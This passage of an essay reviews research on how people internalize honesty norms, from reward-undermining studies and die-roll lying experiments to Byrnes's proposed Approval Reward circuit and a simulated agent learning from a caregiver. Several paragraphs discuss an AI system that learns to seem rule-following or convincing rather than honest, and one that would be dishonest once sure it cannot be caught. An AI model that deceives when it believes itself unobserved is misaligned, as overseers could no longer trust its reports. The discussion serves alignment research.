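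Helping and sharing are closer to social norms than drawing is. *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* (Warneken and Tomasello, 2008) tested 36 children who had already helped an experimenter five times by picking up things she had dropped. She had given a third of them a toy cube that worked an attractive jingling machine, telling them, "For this, you get a cube." She had praised another third and ignored the rest. In the test that followed, she offered the children nothing, and they had to leave an interesting musical toy to help. Those who had received cubes helped on 53 percent of trials, compared with 81 percent after praise and 89 percent after no response.

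A simple reward learner wouldn't behave this way. Suppose helping has a natural value of 0.5 to a child, a cube adds 1, and the child corrects half of each prediction error. After five rewarded helps, the stored value is about 1.47. When the cubes stop, it falls to 0.98, then 0.74, then 0.62. It approaches 0.5 but never drops below it, so previously rewarded children should help at least as much as the others. To explain why they helped less, we have to add something to the model, such as disappointment at the missing cube or a change in how the child understands helping.

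Another possibility is that the children were retaliating against someone who had stopped rewarding them. Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2016), in *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds*, tested this as part of a broader replication with 96 children. Each child worked with a puppet to release marbles from a machine, which gave the child three and the puppet only one. In the reward condition, the puppet offered a balloon, a bracelet or an eraser in return for a marble. When the gifts stopped, these children shared less than children who had received praise or a neutral response, and they also shared less in a new task with stickers. Five of the 16 rewarded children in the first study refused to share any stickers, compared with one after praise and none after a neutral response. In the second study, an experimenter gave the rewards instead of the puppet, and Ulber and colleagues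 concluded that retaliation against the puppet didn't explain the effect.

The helping experiment had only 12 children in each condition, so its percentages are rough. Zapata (2024), in *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas*, repeated the procedure with four-year-olds and found that none of the rewarded children stopped helping. Zapata considers this consistent with the original result, in which only two children stopped completely. But complete refusal is a crude measure, because the original effect was mostly that children helped less often.

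The children in these experiments already want to help. *Toddlers Help Anonymously* (2016) reviews research finding that toddlers help whether or not anyone is watching or thanks them. External rewards can therefore damage a motive that a child already has. This leaves open whether rewards can create that motive in a child who lacks it, though Warneken and Tomasello allow that material rewards might do some good where the wish to help is weak.

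### How general the effect is

Psychologists have argued for decades about how often rewards weaken people's own motivation to do a task. Edward Deci had reported this effect in students who solved puzzles for money, and in 1999 he, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 experiments. Promised material rewards reduced people's later willingness to do the task in their free time. The reduction was 0.40 standard deviations when people were rewarded for taking part, 0.36 for finishing and 0.28 for doing well. Praise increased willingness by 0.33 standard deviations overall. Material rewards tended to harm children's motivation more than college students', and praise tended to help children less.

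Judy Cameron, Katherine Banko and W. David Pierce disagreed that the harm was widespread. In *Pervasive Negative Effects of Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation: The Myth Continues* (2001), they combined the results of 145 experiments and separated interesting tasks from dull ones. Rewards could increase free-time work on dull tasks. On interesting tasks, the effect depended on what people had to do to earn the reward. Both sides accept that promising a prize just for doing something enjoyable can reduce interest in it. Much of the dispute is about which experiments to include and how to sort them.

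Honesty is not usually fun in the way drawing is. *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019) defines intrinsically motivated behavior as what people do out of interest, enjoyment or curiosity. Lepper and Henderlong (2000) discuss four sources of such motivation, namely challenge, curiosity, control and context. None of these is a wish to say only what one believes. But a person can follow a norm as an end in itself, in Kelly's sense, without enjoying it. So the undermining effect doesn't show that paying people for honest reports would make them less honest, though it is a reason to check what happens when the payments stop.

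### Degrees of internalization

Self-determination theory, which Deci and Ryan developed from this research, tries to explain how people come to do useful but unenjoyable things willingly. It describes several degrees to which someone can take over a rule that began as an outside demand. For a speaker in the die case who rolls a 6 and earns nothing by saying so, they would look roughly like this:

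| Degree | Why the speaker reports the 6 |
|---|---|
| External regulation | A false report might bring a fine |
| Introjected regulation | The speaker would feel ashamed or worthless after lying |
| Identified regulation | The speaker thinks honest reports are important |
| Integrated regulation | Honesty fits with the speaker's other values and sense of who they are |

Only the externally regulated speaker has a direct reason to lie when inspections end. The other motives still apply when nobody is checking, but they aren't equivalent. Someone with an introjected rule puts pressure on themselves to follow it without fully accepting the reason for it. They may be honest to protect their opinion of themselves, and could learn to avoid the shame of lying by finding excuses.

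Children may also internalize the wrong rule. NUS describes another Singapore study, which followed 479 families. When the children played a dart game at age six, 61 percent cheated. Children whose fathers had been strict and controlling a year and a half earlier were more self-critical, and self-critical children were more likely to cheat. The researchers suggest that these children felt they had to do well and cheated to avoid feeling inadequate. If so, they had internalized a standard about winning rather than one about honesty.

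Self-determination theory says people internalize a rule more fully when their surroundings support their needs for autonomy, competence and connection with others. Deci, Haleh Eghrari, Brian Patrick and Dean Leone tested part of this in *Facilitating Internalization* (1994). They asked students to do a tedious task, watching for dots of light on a screen. They varied whether the students heard a reason for the task, an acknowledgment that it was boring, and language that emphasized choice over control. Students who got more of this support were more likely to continue when they were free to stop. Among these students, those who continued also tended to report more freedom and enjoyment. With little support, those who continued tended to report less of both, and some seemed to be pressuring themselves. The experiment is useful because it measured feelings as well as behavior, although it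 relied on students' own reports of those feelings.

### Reasons and relationships

The psychologist Martin Hoffman thought what parents say while disciplining a child is especially important. He used the term induction for pointing out to a child how the child's behavior has affected someone else. He contrasted it with withdrawal of love and with power assertion, which includes force, threats and taking away privileges. In his theory, mild pressure gets the child's attention, and the explanation directs it toward the victim. Too much pressure makes the child think about the punishment instead. If the discipline works, the child later remembers the message but not who said it, so the idea seems to be the child's own.

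An explanation, like an explicit instruction, can convey an inner-state norm that a scolding would leave unclear. Telling a child "Your sister trusted you, and you knew it wasn't true" identifies the deception. The child can also apply that explanation to lies nobody has discovered, because the child knows which statements were lies.

The evidence is suggestive but mostly correlational. In *Parent Discipline and the Child's Moral Development* (1967), Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein studied seventh-graders and their parents. They found that frequent induction and infrequent power assertion went with stronger guilt and other signs of an internalized conscience among middle-class children, but they found few such relationships among lower-class children. A child's conscience may also affect the parents' discipline, because a child who already feels sorry is easier to reason with.

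Grazyna Kochanska distinguished committed compliance, in which a child eagerly adopts a parent's request as if it were the child's own goal, from situational compliance, in which the child cooperates but needs constant support. When asked to clear up toys, a child showing committed compliance might carry on without reminders, while a child showing situational compliance might stop each time the mother looks away. Both could still put away the same number of toys.

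Kochanska and Nazan Aksan watched 103 mothers and their two- and three-year-olds in situations like this (*Mother-Child Mutually Positive Affect*, 1995). Children who showed more committed compliance were more likely to keep their mother's rules when left alone, for example by leaving a shelf of attractive toys untouched. Situational compliance didn't predict this. Committed compliance was associated with warmth shared between mother and child, but not with forceful control. Kochanska's later studies followed children over several years and included games that a child could win only by breaking the rules while the experimenter was away.

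This is some of the best evidence that similar obedience can come from different motives, and that the difference shows when the parent leaves, though it mostly concerns visible rules. Kochanska also found that the same parenting didn't suit every child. Gentle discipline seemed to help fearful children develop a conscience, while for bolder children a secure and responsive relationship with the mother mattered more. A slight rebuke is enough to make a fearful child uneasy about a misdeed, but a bolder child may need another reason to care about the mother's wishes.

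### Honest reports that nobody can check

In the experiments with children, a hidden camera or a returning adult could reveal what each child had done, but Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi had only group totals from the Zurich die experiment.

The inference works as follows. An honest group should report each number about 16.7 percent of the time. In the basic version, only about 6.4 percent of people taking part for the first time reported a 6, which earned nothing. Nobody has a financial reason to claim a 6 falsely, so these reports presumably came from people who had really rolled one. If a fraction h of the group always tells the truth, a sixth of them will roll a 6, and so

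h ÷ 6 = 0.064, which gives h ≈ 0.39.

At the other end of the scale, about 35 percent reported a 5. If a fraction m always claims a 5 and everyone else reports a 5 only after rolling one, then

m + (1 − m) ÷ 6 = 0.35, which gives m ≈ 0.22.

This is where the estimates of 39 percent honest people and about 20 percent complete liars come from. Reports of 4 were also more common than chance would predict, at about 27 percent. So some people lied but didn't take as much money as they could have, which Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi call partial lying.

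The method needs large groups. Among 60 honest people we would expect 10 fives, give or take about 3, so 21 fives would be strong evidence of lying. Among 12 people, 4 fives instead of the expected 2 would be very weak evidence. The estimate of 39 percent comes entirely from people who rolled a 6, who had the most to gain by lying. Someone who lies to turn nothing into 5 francs might not lie to turn 4 francs into 5. The figure therefore better describes the share of people who resist the largest temptation in this experiment than the share who are honest in general.

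The pattern changed little across the other versions. Sealed envelopes, which kept the experimenter from knowing who had reported what, increased lying slightly. Lying fell slightly when the money came from another participant. People who took part again were significantly less honest than before. A model-free habit of truthful reporting would fade like this after a few lies went unpunished. But people may also have worked out that lying in the experiment was safe, or become less worried about looking greedy.

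People can be less consistently honest outside the laboratory. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi cite a field study in which people who took newspapers from unattended boxes paid on average a third of the price.

David Pascual-Ezama and colleagues asked 172 people to roll a virtual die on a website that secretly recorded the results, so the researchers could see who lied. According to Discover's *The Many Kinds of Dishonesty*, 60 percent were less than fully honest. Some people broke the rule that only the first roll counts by rolling until they got a good number, which they then reported accurately. They seem to have wanted to report a number they had actually rolled. Researchers who had only group averages couldn't tell these people from those who made a number up.

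Children also pass up some of the money or prizes they could get by lying. Bucciol and Piovesan (2011), in *Luck or cheating?*, asked children to toss a coin in private and rewarded them for reporting only one of the two outcomes. The children reported the winning side more than half the time, but far from always, and asking them not to cheat reduced the excess. *On the developmental origin of intrinsic honesty* extended such tests to children as young as three, using unverifiable draws of colored balls and a sample from outside the Western societies studied in most research. According to its review of earlier work, older children and adolescents, like adults, behave as if they are averse to lying.

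### Being honest and looking honest

*Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2019), by Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond, combined 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. On the Zurich scale, where honest people would average 2.50 francs and complete liars would take 5, that would mean an average of about 3.10 francs. Larger payments made little difference, even when up to 50 dollars was at stake.

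Another large review, *The Truth About Lies* by Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, found less uniform results. It combined 565 experiments that used die rolls, coin flips, scored puzzles and messages between players. The size of the reward did affect dishonesty, and people lied more in laboratories than in the field. The review also found substantial evidence of publication bias, meaning that striking results were more likely to be published.

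Giving up money doesn't by itself show a concern for truth, since people may also want to look honest. Abeler and colleagues therefore compared several possible motives, which a simplified formula can illustrate:

utility = payment − c × (1 if the report is false, otherwise 0) − r × (chance that the audience thinks it is false)

Here c is the mismatch cost from the earlier discussion of representing norms, and r measures how much the speaker cares about appearing honest. The chance in the last term depends on what the audience can see. When the roll is private, the audience sees only the report, and the payment also depends only on the report. A speaker with no mismatch cost would therefore have no reason to let the actual roll affect what they say. They would report whichever number offered the best combination of money and reputation, even if it was lower than their roll.

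Abeler and colleagues tested such predictions in new experiments with more than 1,600 people. They varied how common the high-paying outcome was, which affects how suspicious it looks to claim it. Suppose 30 percent of people who draw the low outcome claim the high one. If only 10 percent of people really draw the high outcome, 73 percent of the claims to it are lies. If 60 percent really draw it, only 17 percent are. People who drew the low outcome lied more when the high outcome was common, whereas someone who cared only about the mismatch between claim and truth would have lied equally often in both cases. People also lied less when the experimenter could see what they had really drawn, even though lying still carried no fine. Both results indicate that people care about appearing honest.

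But Abeler and colleagues found almost no sign that people who drew the high outcome reported the low one to look honest, as some would if they cared only about appearances. Telling some participants that many others had made high reports also made no clear difference, which counts against the idea that people mainly copy others. The explanation that fits best is that people both dislike lying and want to seem honest. Some people do falsely report a lower outcome when very little money is at stake, so the balance between these two motives can shift with the situation.

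The combination also helps explain partial lying. In Zurich, 35 percent of reported rolls were 5s. Honest rolls could account for only 16.7 percent, so more than half of the reported 5s must have been lies. A 4 was less suspicious, so someone who wanted extra money without looking like an obvious liar could claim one. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi add that people may also lie partially to keep a favorable opinion of themselves.

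The mismatch cost is the closest these experiments come to showing that people care about an inner state, because it makes the report depend on something that doesn't affect the payment and that the audience can't see. The experiments don't identify the source of this cost. A speaker may value honesty, fear guilt, protect a flattering self-image or have a strong habit of reading out what is in front of them. People who misread their dice would help to show whether speakers care about reporting what they believe or what is true, but such people are too rare to show up in group averages. Nobody in these experiments faced the camera test, in which an honest report would look false.

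### What people bring with them

The common difficulty is that experimenters add a reward or a threat to a person who already has many motives. Freedman randomly assigned boys to a mild or a severe threat, but the anger in the severe threat mattered to them partly because children fear angry adults. If praise worked on Warneken and Tomasello's toddlers, it did so because they cared about an adult's response. Hoffman's explanations rely on a child's empathy, and self-determination theory treats the need for connection with others as innate. The students in Zurich had spent about twenty years among people who praised honesty, punished some lies and explained why lying was wrong.

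Random assignment makes the groups similar on average but doesn't remove these drives, so a difference between the groups shows what a certificate or threat does to children who already have them. To learn what external reward can do alone, researchers would need a comparison group of people with no inborn interest in approval, fear of anger or distress at another's pain, and no such group exists. Even people who lack one of these reactions usually have others. If evolution built rewards for social thoughts into the human brain, as Byrnes believes, then a child who feels bad about an undiscovered lie may be responding to an inner-state reward that was present from birth. But the child would behave the same way if the feeling had been learned entirely from other people's visible reactions, and researchers can't determine from these experiments which explanation is correct.

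## Proposals that the brain rewards social thoughts directly

Byrnes thinks people follow norms largely because evolution gave them rewards for social thoughts. A speaker who rolls a die in private could then feel bad about misreporting the result just by imagining what a friend would think. This feeling would be part of the speaker's primary reward, whether or not lying had ever led to a fine.

### How a brain could reward a thought

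Byrnes's theory divides the brain into two parts, according to *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, a sympathetic summary in Asterisk. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, acquires knowledge from experience. The steering subsystem, which is mostly hardwired, supplies goals and rewards. It consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem, at the base of the brain.

A hardwired circuit can easily reward a sweet taste, but it is harder to see how one could reward the discovery that Xiu finds you cute. Your cortex stores what it has learned about Xiu and about being found cute in patterns that differ from one brain to the next, so genes can't specify in advance which pattern should feel good. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem and proposes a solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024).

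The process begins with simple detectors in the brainstem that respond to faces, voices, ways of walking and eye contact. They switch on a signal that Byrnes calls "thinking of a conspecific" (another member of the same species).

Learning then extends the signal to people who aren't there. In Byrnes's spider example, an innate detector makes people jumpy when something skitters across their field of view. A predictor learns which thoughts tend to accompany this reaction, and can later trigger it when someone merely hears that a spider is behind them. In the same way, thinking of an absent friend could trigger the signal for another person.

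The circuit also needs a signal for what the other person feels. Byrnes suggests that another predictor learns from a person's own experience which bodily state goes with the idea of a feeling, such as stress. When the signal for another person comes on, attention to one's own body drops for a fraction of a second, so any feeling that the cortex represents at that moment probably belongs to the other person. If Zoe looks stressed, the predictor signals stress, and the circuit treats the stress as Zoe's.

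The circuit turns this information into a reward. In simplified form,

reward = (+1 for a friend, −1 for an enemy) × how important the encounter feels × how pleased the other person seems

where the last term is negative if the person seems displeased. Importance depends on a brief rise in physiological arousal, the bodily alertness that comes with high stakes. A boss's opinion can therefore matter more than a neighbor's, even if both are friendly. Byrnes's nine-year-old craved his parents' admiration but hardly cared about that of a four-year-old who idolized him.

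*Social drives 1* (2025) names the rewards this circuit would produce. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant when a friend seems happy and unpleasant when a friend suffers. Approval Reward is the special case in which the friend is thinking about you, so it makes you want others to like and admire you. Byrnes thinks one circuit can produce both because eye contact and greetings activate it strongly, and someone who looks at you or says hello is usually thinking about you. With enemies, the same circuit produces spite and a desire to pick fights.

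These rewards don't always improve behavior. Sympathy Reward gives people a reason to help someone who is suffering, but also a reason to look away, or to decide that the sufferer is unimportant or deserves it. Similarly, a liar could avoid discomfort by not thinking about the person they deceived.

### Why Byrnes doubts that learned values are enough

People might instead come to value approval the way the rat in the first section came to value the cord. A smiling caregiver often goes on to feed or comfort a baby, so smiles could gain value by leading to other rewards, without any special circuit.

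Byrnes objects that values of this kind fade when they stop predicting reward. If only the sight of a spider were unpleasant in itself, someone who saw a large spider could close their eyes and feel better. The idea of an unseen spider might be frightening at first because it resembles the sight of one, but the person would learn from experience that unseen spiders bring no penalty. The fear can last only if the thought of a nearby spider itself triggers a negative reward. Byrnes calls this generalization "upstream" of the reward, meaning that learning affects what triggers the reward as well as what the learner expects.

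In the die case, a speaker who only predicted a friend's disapproval would learn from lying in private that no disapproval follows. But if imagining the disapproval is itself a penalty, as bad as losing 1.20 francs, it will outweigh the 1 franc gained from each lie, no matter how many lies the speaker tells.

But the predictor that triggers the penalty is also learned, so the difficulty remains. If each undiscovered lie weakened the penalty by a tenth, it would fall from 1.20 to 1.08 and then to 0.97, and the third lie would bring a net reward. In Byrnes's theory, the brain can turn a predictor's learning on and off, which might solve this problem. In his spider example, the predictor learns only while the person attends to what they see, so daydreams can trigger it without changing it. If imagined approval works the same way, private lies might leave the penalty intact. Whether honesty would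 last depends on this conjecture.

### Pride in being honest

Imagined approval is weaker than a real compliment, but it is available at any time. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes suggests that Approval Reward probably affects most people thousands of times a day, even when they are alone. For example, someone saving for a car may enjoy the saving itself because they are proud of the plan and imagine telling friends about it.

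Byrnes thinks that pride develops from this habit. When people think about themselves, they tend to imagine how they look to others, so it feels good to see themselves as the kind of person their friends admire. This could also explain why people want to have certain desires, as when a student who dislikes homework wishes they liked it. Byrnes argues that people mostly endorse the desires that would impress their friends if their friends could read their minds. Their friends can't, but he says that the brain's reward function does have access to a person's thoughts.

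This idea could explain how learning from reward extends from visible conduct to inner states. Suppose a woman's friends admire sincerity, and she is about to apologize without feeling any regret. The apology may seem fine to her if she imagines them listening to her words, but it will seem shameful if she imagines them knowing what she feels.

Approval Reward is an inner-state reward that responds to how somebody would feel. It differs from the mismatch cost in the earlier discussion of how to represent honesty, because Byrnes says the circuit can't respond directly to what anyone believes or sees. The match between belief and report affects the reward only if the speaker imagines an audience that knows about it and cares. In the camera example, the speaker saw a 3 but the record will show a 4. An imagined friend who looks only at the record would approve of reporting 4, while one who knew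 what the speaker saw would approve of reporting 3.

Byrnes contrasts human pride with what he expects of a robot whose trainer secretly presses a reward button whenever it seems to follow the rules. He thinks the robot would come to want people to see it follow the rules, for the same reasons he gives in his argument about undetected violations. It would have no reason to take pride in obedience that nobody saw.

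One reader of the essay pointed to a related precedent in Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, in which people want to deserve praise as well as receive it, and judge themselves by imagining an impartial spectator. Another objected that an idea broad enough to explain saving for a car could explain almost anything, and couldn't see what it predicts that rival theories don't. This objection is serious because an explanation that appeals to an imagined audience can fit nearly any choice unless researchers can independently find out whom the person was imagining.

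### Whether pride needs a chance of getting caught

In July 2026, Byrnes published *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, which discusses whether a future AI system with human-like social rewards would be trustworthy. Much of it is written as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist, and he uses his own honesty as the main example.

When Byrnes feels tempted to say something dishonest, he often pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. The pessimist concludes that his honesty depends on at least a slight chance of getting caught. On this view, a being capable enough to rule out discovery would never picture getting caught, and nothing else would keep it from being dishonest.

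The optimist examines when the worry occurs. Byrnes worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind. But when he is confident that he is right, he hardly minds disagreeing with people in public, even if he knows they will think less of him for it. If he mainly feared disapproval, the disagreements should bother him more. He concludes that he takes pride in being honest and correct, and fears failing at that, "especially publicly but also even privately".

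This is one person's account of his own motives, and it combines pride in being correct with pride in being honest. The two differ, because someone who misreads a die can report the roll honestly and still be wrong.

The optimist also points out that people can care what a cartoon character would think of them, and nobody can win the character's approval by deception because the character doesn't exist. The pessimist replies that people need real contact with others to keep feeling this way, and that they often start to behave badly or irrationally when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample. He had great power in Singapore for about 30 years and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. But his power was never absolute, so he always had some reason to care what others thought.

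Byrnes ends up believing that some virtuous motives can survive extreme differences in power, but only if they develop in the right way.

### Two routes to a virtue

Byrnes describes two ways someone could come to be proud of a trait, and regards them as ends of a spectrum. His example is Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. In the "person-first" route, people Bob admires love wine, so he takes it up and enjoys their real or imagined approval. In the "desire-first" route, Bob loves the taste of wine first, then comes to admire others who share his enthusiasm and feels proud to resemble them.

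The person-first route has a weakness when the trait is honesty. Byrnes expects a learner to acquire "coming across as honest" before honesty, because another person's immediate reaction depends on how the learner comes across. A made-up set of 100 statements illustrates this:

| Statement | Number | Listener approves |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and convincing | 80 | Yes |
| Honest but unconvincing | 5 | No |
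| Dishonest but convincing | 10 | Yes |
| Dishonest and unconvincing | 5 | No |

Honesty helps predict approval, since listeners approve of 94 percent of the honest statements and 67 percent of the dishonest ones. But convincingness predicts approval perfectly, so honesty adds nothing once the learner takes convincingness into account. A learner who wants approval from these listeners therefore has a reason to become convincing, and being honest is only one way to do that.

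A trainer could try to reward honest conduct first and then, before the learner discovered how to deceive, stop its reactions from changing. Byrnes doubts this would work, because he doesn't think sincere goodness would come first. Explicit instruction might help children more than this simple example allows.

Byrnes prefers the desire-first route, starting from a dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding things. Someone with these feelings would enjoy the company of people who explain things clearly and truthfully, come to admire them, and then feel proud of being honest and clear. He thinks this is how he acquired his own scruples.

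Curiosity alone doesn't make anyone honest, because a swindler also benefits from understanding the world. In Byrnes's theory, Approval Reward has to turn a private love of understanding into pride in sharing what one understands. He suspects that people also tend to feel as if others share their enthusiasms, but he is unsure how this works. He concedes that this route from curiosity to honesty seems convoluted, and that he may like it partly because it resembles his own temperament.

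### Whether the labels should keep changing

The same notes describe what Byrnes calls the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". Suppose some source, such as an innate circuit, a parent or an AI developer, labels events as honest or dishonest, and the learner acquires immediate good or bad feelings from the labels. Either the feelings keep changing in response to new labels, or they stop changing at some point.

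If the labels keep changing, the learner will eventually face situations in which they no longer match what they were meant to capture. For example, a girl's parents might teach her to feel bad about making false statements. As an adult, she writes advertisements, and all her colleagues praise her when she uses a statistic that is true but misleading. If approval continues to shape her feelings, misleading people in this way will come to feel honest to her.

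If her feelings stop changing, the praise can't corrupt them, but they may not apply to the new situation at all. As a child, she learned to feel bad about saying untrue things, and every word of the advertisement is true. Her feelings still respond to the kinds of lie she knew at six, even though her understanding of the world has changed.

Byrnes finds both options uncomfortable. He leans toward letting the feelings keep changing, because that is how people already live, and hopes that a learner with foresight would protect the values it considers important. The woman writing advertisements might notice how the praise was changing her and look for different work, but she would see the change as a reason to leave only if she already cared about honesty.

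The dilemma also explains why the pessimist thinks pride must occasionally be tested against real experience. A fixed reaction can lose its meaning, but if the reaction can change, a person can learn that private lies are safe.

### Why anyone would begin to enforce a norm

Approval Reward more easily explains why people follow norms than why they punish others for breaking them. A reader raised this problem with Byrnes. Where people already punish liars, punishing one shows that you value honesty, and others who value it will approve. But before anyone had punished a liar, nobody would have seen punishment that way, so approval alone would have given no one a reason to start.

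Byrnes replied with a two-step account in which quarrels can begin without any norm. Suppose Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one. Beth is making Alice's evening worse, so Alice starts to see her as an enemy, gets angry and wants to punish her. After seeing many such quarrels, everyone learns that people who get angry at someone usually dislike what that person is doing.

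Once people know this pattern, they can use it to win approval. Suppose Carol admires Doris, who values honesty. If Carol gets angry at Ella for lying, Doris will infer that Carol values honesty too. Carol expects this, so the idea of getting angry at Ella appeals to her. The same process would work for a norm about baggy jeans, which could explain why people punish harmless violations.

The reader found this plausible but wanted to know how one person comes to see another as an enemy, which Byrnes hasn't worked out in detail. Byrnes's answer also relies on something besides Approval Reward, since the anger in the first quarrel comes from a conflict of interests. Carol may punish lies sincerely, but her reward is Doris's good opinion, so she has more reason to object to lies that Doris would recognize.

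### Evidence from the brain

Byrnes regards the theory's division of the brain, innate detectors and learned predictors as well established. He feels fairly good about his account of how the brain reads other people's feelings, but considers his proposed circuits for particular social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". He guesses that the neurons that signal another person lie in or near the medial preoptic part of the hypothalamus. As far as he knows, scientists have not yet identified the neurons that would distinguish friends from enemies.

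Brain scans of people are unlikely to find the proposed circuits soon. The hypothalamus is too small to show up readily on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the usual method of measuring human brain activity, according to an interview published by the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London. Byrnes suggests finding an innate face detector in the brain, tracing its connections and studying each target in turn. Animal behavior provides only indirect evidence. Rats free trapped companions when they feel friendly toward them, but Byrnes notes that they might simply find the sound of a happy rat rewarding.

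The first step has the best support. In *Eye Contact Detection in Humans from Birth*, Teresa Farroni and colleagues (2002) found that newborns look longer at a face looking directly at them than at one looking away. The babies were a few days old, so they had little time to learn this preference from its consequences. However, the finding doesn't show that newborns care what the other person thinks.

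Adults' brains respond to approval much as they respond to money. Keise Izuma, Daisuke Saito and Norihiro Sadato (2008) showed people in a scanner what strangers supposedly thought of them. Favorable descriptions activated parts of the striatum, a region involved in reward and learning, that also responded to winning money. This supports the idea that approval is rewarding, but it doesn't show whether approval is a primary reward or acquired its value during life, because the striatum also responds to things people learn to value, such as money.

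In a later experiment, the same researchers asked people to choose between giving money to charity and keeping it. Activity in the striatum was especially high when people gave in front of observers and when they kept the money with no one watching. Imagined approval evidently didn't make up for the missing audience. Byrnes's theory allows for this, because it treats imagined approval as weaker than real approval, but a learner who cared only about actual observers would behave the same way.

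Molly Crockett and colleagues studied a moral choice more directly in 2017. As Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018) explain in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, people chose between smaller and larger sums of money, where the larger sum came with more painful electric shocks. In some trials they received the shocks themselves, and in others an anonymous stranger did. The value of the more harmful option was

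V = (1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks

where κ, a number between 0 and 1, measures aversion to harm. A person with a κ of 0.25 would accept an extra shock for a third of a unit of money. At 0.4 the price would be two thirds. On average, people demanded more money to shock the stranger than to shock themselves.

A higher κ for strangers could mean that another person's pain matters more, or that money earned by causing it matters less. The scans supported the second explanation. The difference between people's brain responses to the stranger's pain and to their own didn't predict how much extra money they demanded to shock the stranger. But the people who demanded the most extra money had a weaker response in the dorsal striatum to money earned from shocking the stranger than to money earned from shocking themselves. Activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex also varied with how blameworthy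 the harmful choices were.

This pattern fits Approval Reward better than Sympathy Reward, because the stranger's suffering seems to have mattered less than the fact that the money was ill-gotten. Yu and colleagues suggest that guilt or the expectation of blame might reduce the value of such gains. But ordinary learning could produce the same result. After a lifetime of being scolded for selfish harm, a person could assign a low stored value, of the kind Cushman describes, to shocking someone for money. The experiment measured a value that adults already had, so it can't show where the value came from.

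The same is true of related work. *Neural basis of corruption in power-holders* found that people deciding whether to accept a bribe represented the wrong of helping a cheat and the harm to a third party in different brain areas, and combined both into a single value signal in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. *Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences* found that people calculate the value of saving or harming others in much the same way as the value of money, but in different brain areas. These results are evidence that people include moral concerns when they calculate value. But the areas in the bribery study are all in the cortex, which Byrnes thinks learns its contents from experience, so neither he nor a critic can identify them as the innate circuit.

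One experiment on lying fits a learned aversion somewhat better than a fixed internal penalty. In *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty*, Neil Garrett and colleagues (2016) gave people repeated chances to gain by misleading a partner. Their lies grew larger over time, while the response of the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, weakened. A larger drop in the response predicted a larger increase in the next lie. Byrnes could reply that the predictors behind Approval Reward were adjusting to lies that had no consequences, but that would mean imagined disapproval wears off with safe practice, as an ordinary habit does.

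### Psychopathy as a test

People with psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by callousness, lack of remorse and often impulsiveness, seem to offer a natural test. Byrnes, who uses the word "sociopath", thinks most of them have very weak Approval Reward and Sympathy Reward. He suspects the cause is low physiological arousal. Because arousal multiplies the social rewards in the circuit he proposes, low arousal would weaken these rewards while leaving hunger and most other drives at normal strength.

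If a speaker's arousal were a third of the usual level, the weight of imagined disapproval would fall from 1.20 francs to 0.40, and a safe lie would be worthwhile. This speaker might still report honestly when inspections were likely. The theory therefore predicts that some people understand norms and follow them for the incentives but rarely internalize them. When a reader asked why such people often seek status, Byrnes answered that they mostly want dominance, which he attributes to a separate drive to make others afraid. He said they may also seek admiration as a means to something else.

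If people with psychopathy learned from ordinary rewards and punishments as well as anyone else, weak social rewards would be a likely explanation for their indifference to norms. Joseph Newman and David Kosson (1986) tested this kind of learning in prisoners, who had to find out by trial and error which numbers to respond to. When correct responses won money and wrong ones lost it, prisoners with psychopathy responded to the wrong numbers more often than other prisoners did. When the task involved only punishment, they did about as well as the others.

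People with psychopathy can learn from punishment, but they seem to learn less from it while pursuing a reward. Most temptations to lie involve both a possible reward and a possible punishment. A child who learned less from scoldings when there was something to gain would acquire a weaker aversion to profitable lies, even if the child's social rewards were normal. Ordinary learned values could therefore explain the same indifference to norms.

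People may also differ in how strongly they respond to the rewards themselves. Joshua Buckholtz and colleagues (2010) found that, among volunteers from the general population, those with more impulsive and antisocial traits had stronger responses in the brain's dopamine system to both amphetamine and the prospect of winning money. A speaker who finds 1 franc more exciting will need a larger penalty, of any kind, to stay honest.

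A better test would measure these influences separately in the same people. Researchers could record how strongly each person responds to approval, how well they learn from losing money and how much they want to win it, then ask them to report die rolls that only they can see. Byrnes's theory predicts that among people who learn equally well and want the money equally, those who respond less to approval would lie more. But adults may have partly learned their response to approval, so this result wouldn't prove that the response was innate.

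## Simulated agents that learn norms from approval and sanctions

In a simulation, unlike in an experiment on people, researchers choose every primary reward. They can also remove the source of approval and record what the agent does next.

### A learner whose caregiver leaves

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, asked how behavior learned from a caregiver's approval could persist after the caregiver is gone. Their agent moves around a five-by-five grid with a green goal square and three obstacles in random positions. It can turn on the spot or step forward. Each step forward earns a reward of −0.045, the only reward from the environment itself. A simulated caregiver gives the agent a reward of 0.4 whenever it reaches the green square, and the program then generates a new grid.

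An ordinary reinforcement learner steadily improved while the caregiver was present. After 6,000 episodes of 20 steps each, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner removed the caregiver but let the agent keep learning. Its performance quickly fell to zero.

The agent gives up the goal after the caregiver has gone because it is still learning correctly from the rewards it gets. If the goal is four steps away, the trip brings a penalty of 0.18 and a reward of 0.4 from the caregiver, for a net gain of 0.22. Without the caregiver, the same trip brings the penalty and no reward, so the agent does better by turning on the spot.

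Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then gave another agent an extra part, which they call an internal social reward model. This is a neural network that takes in a situation and an action and predicts how much the caregiver would pay. The agent's total reward is

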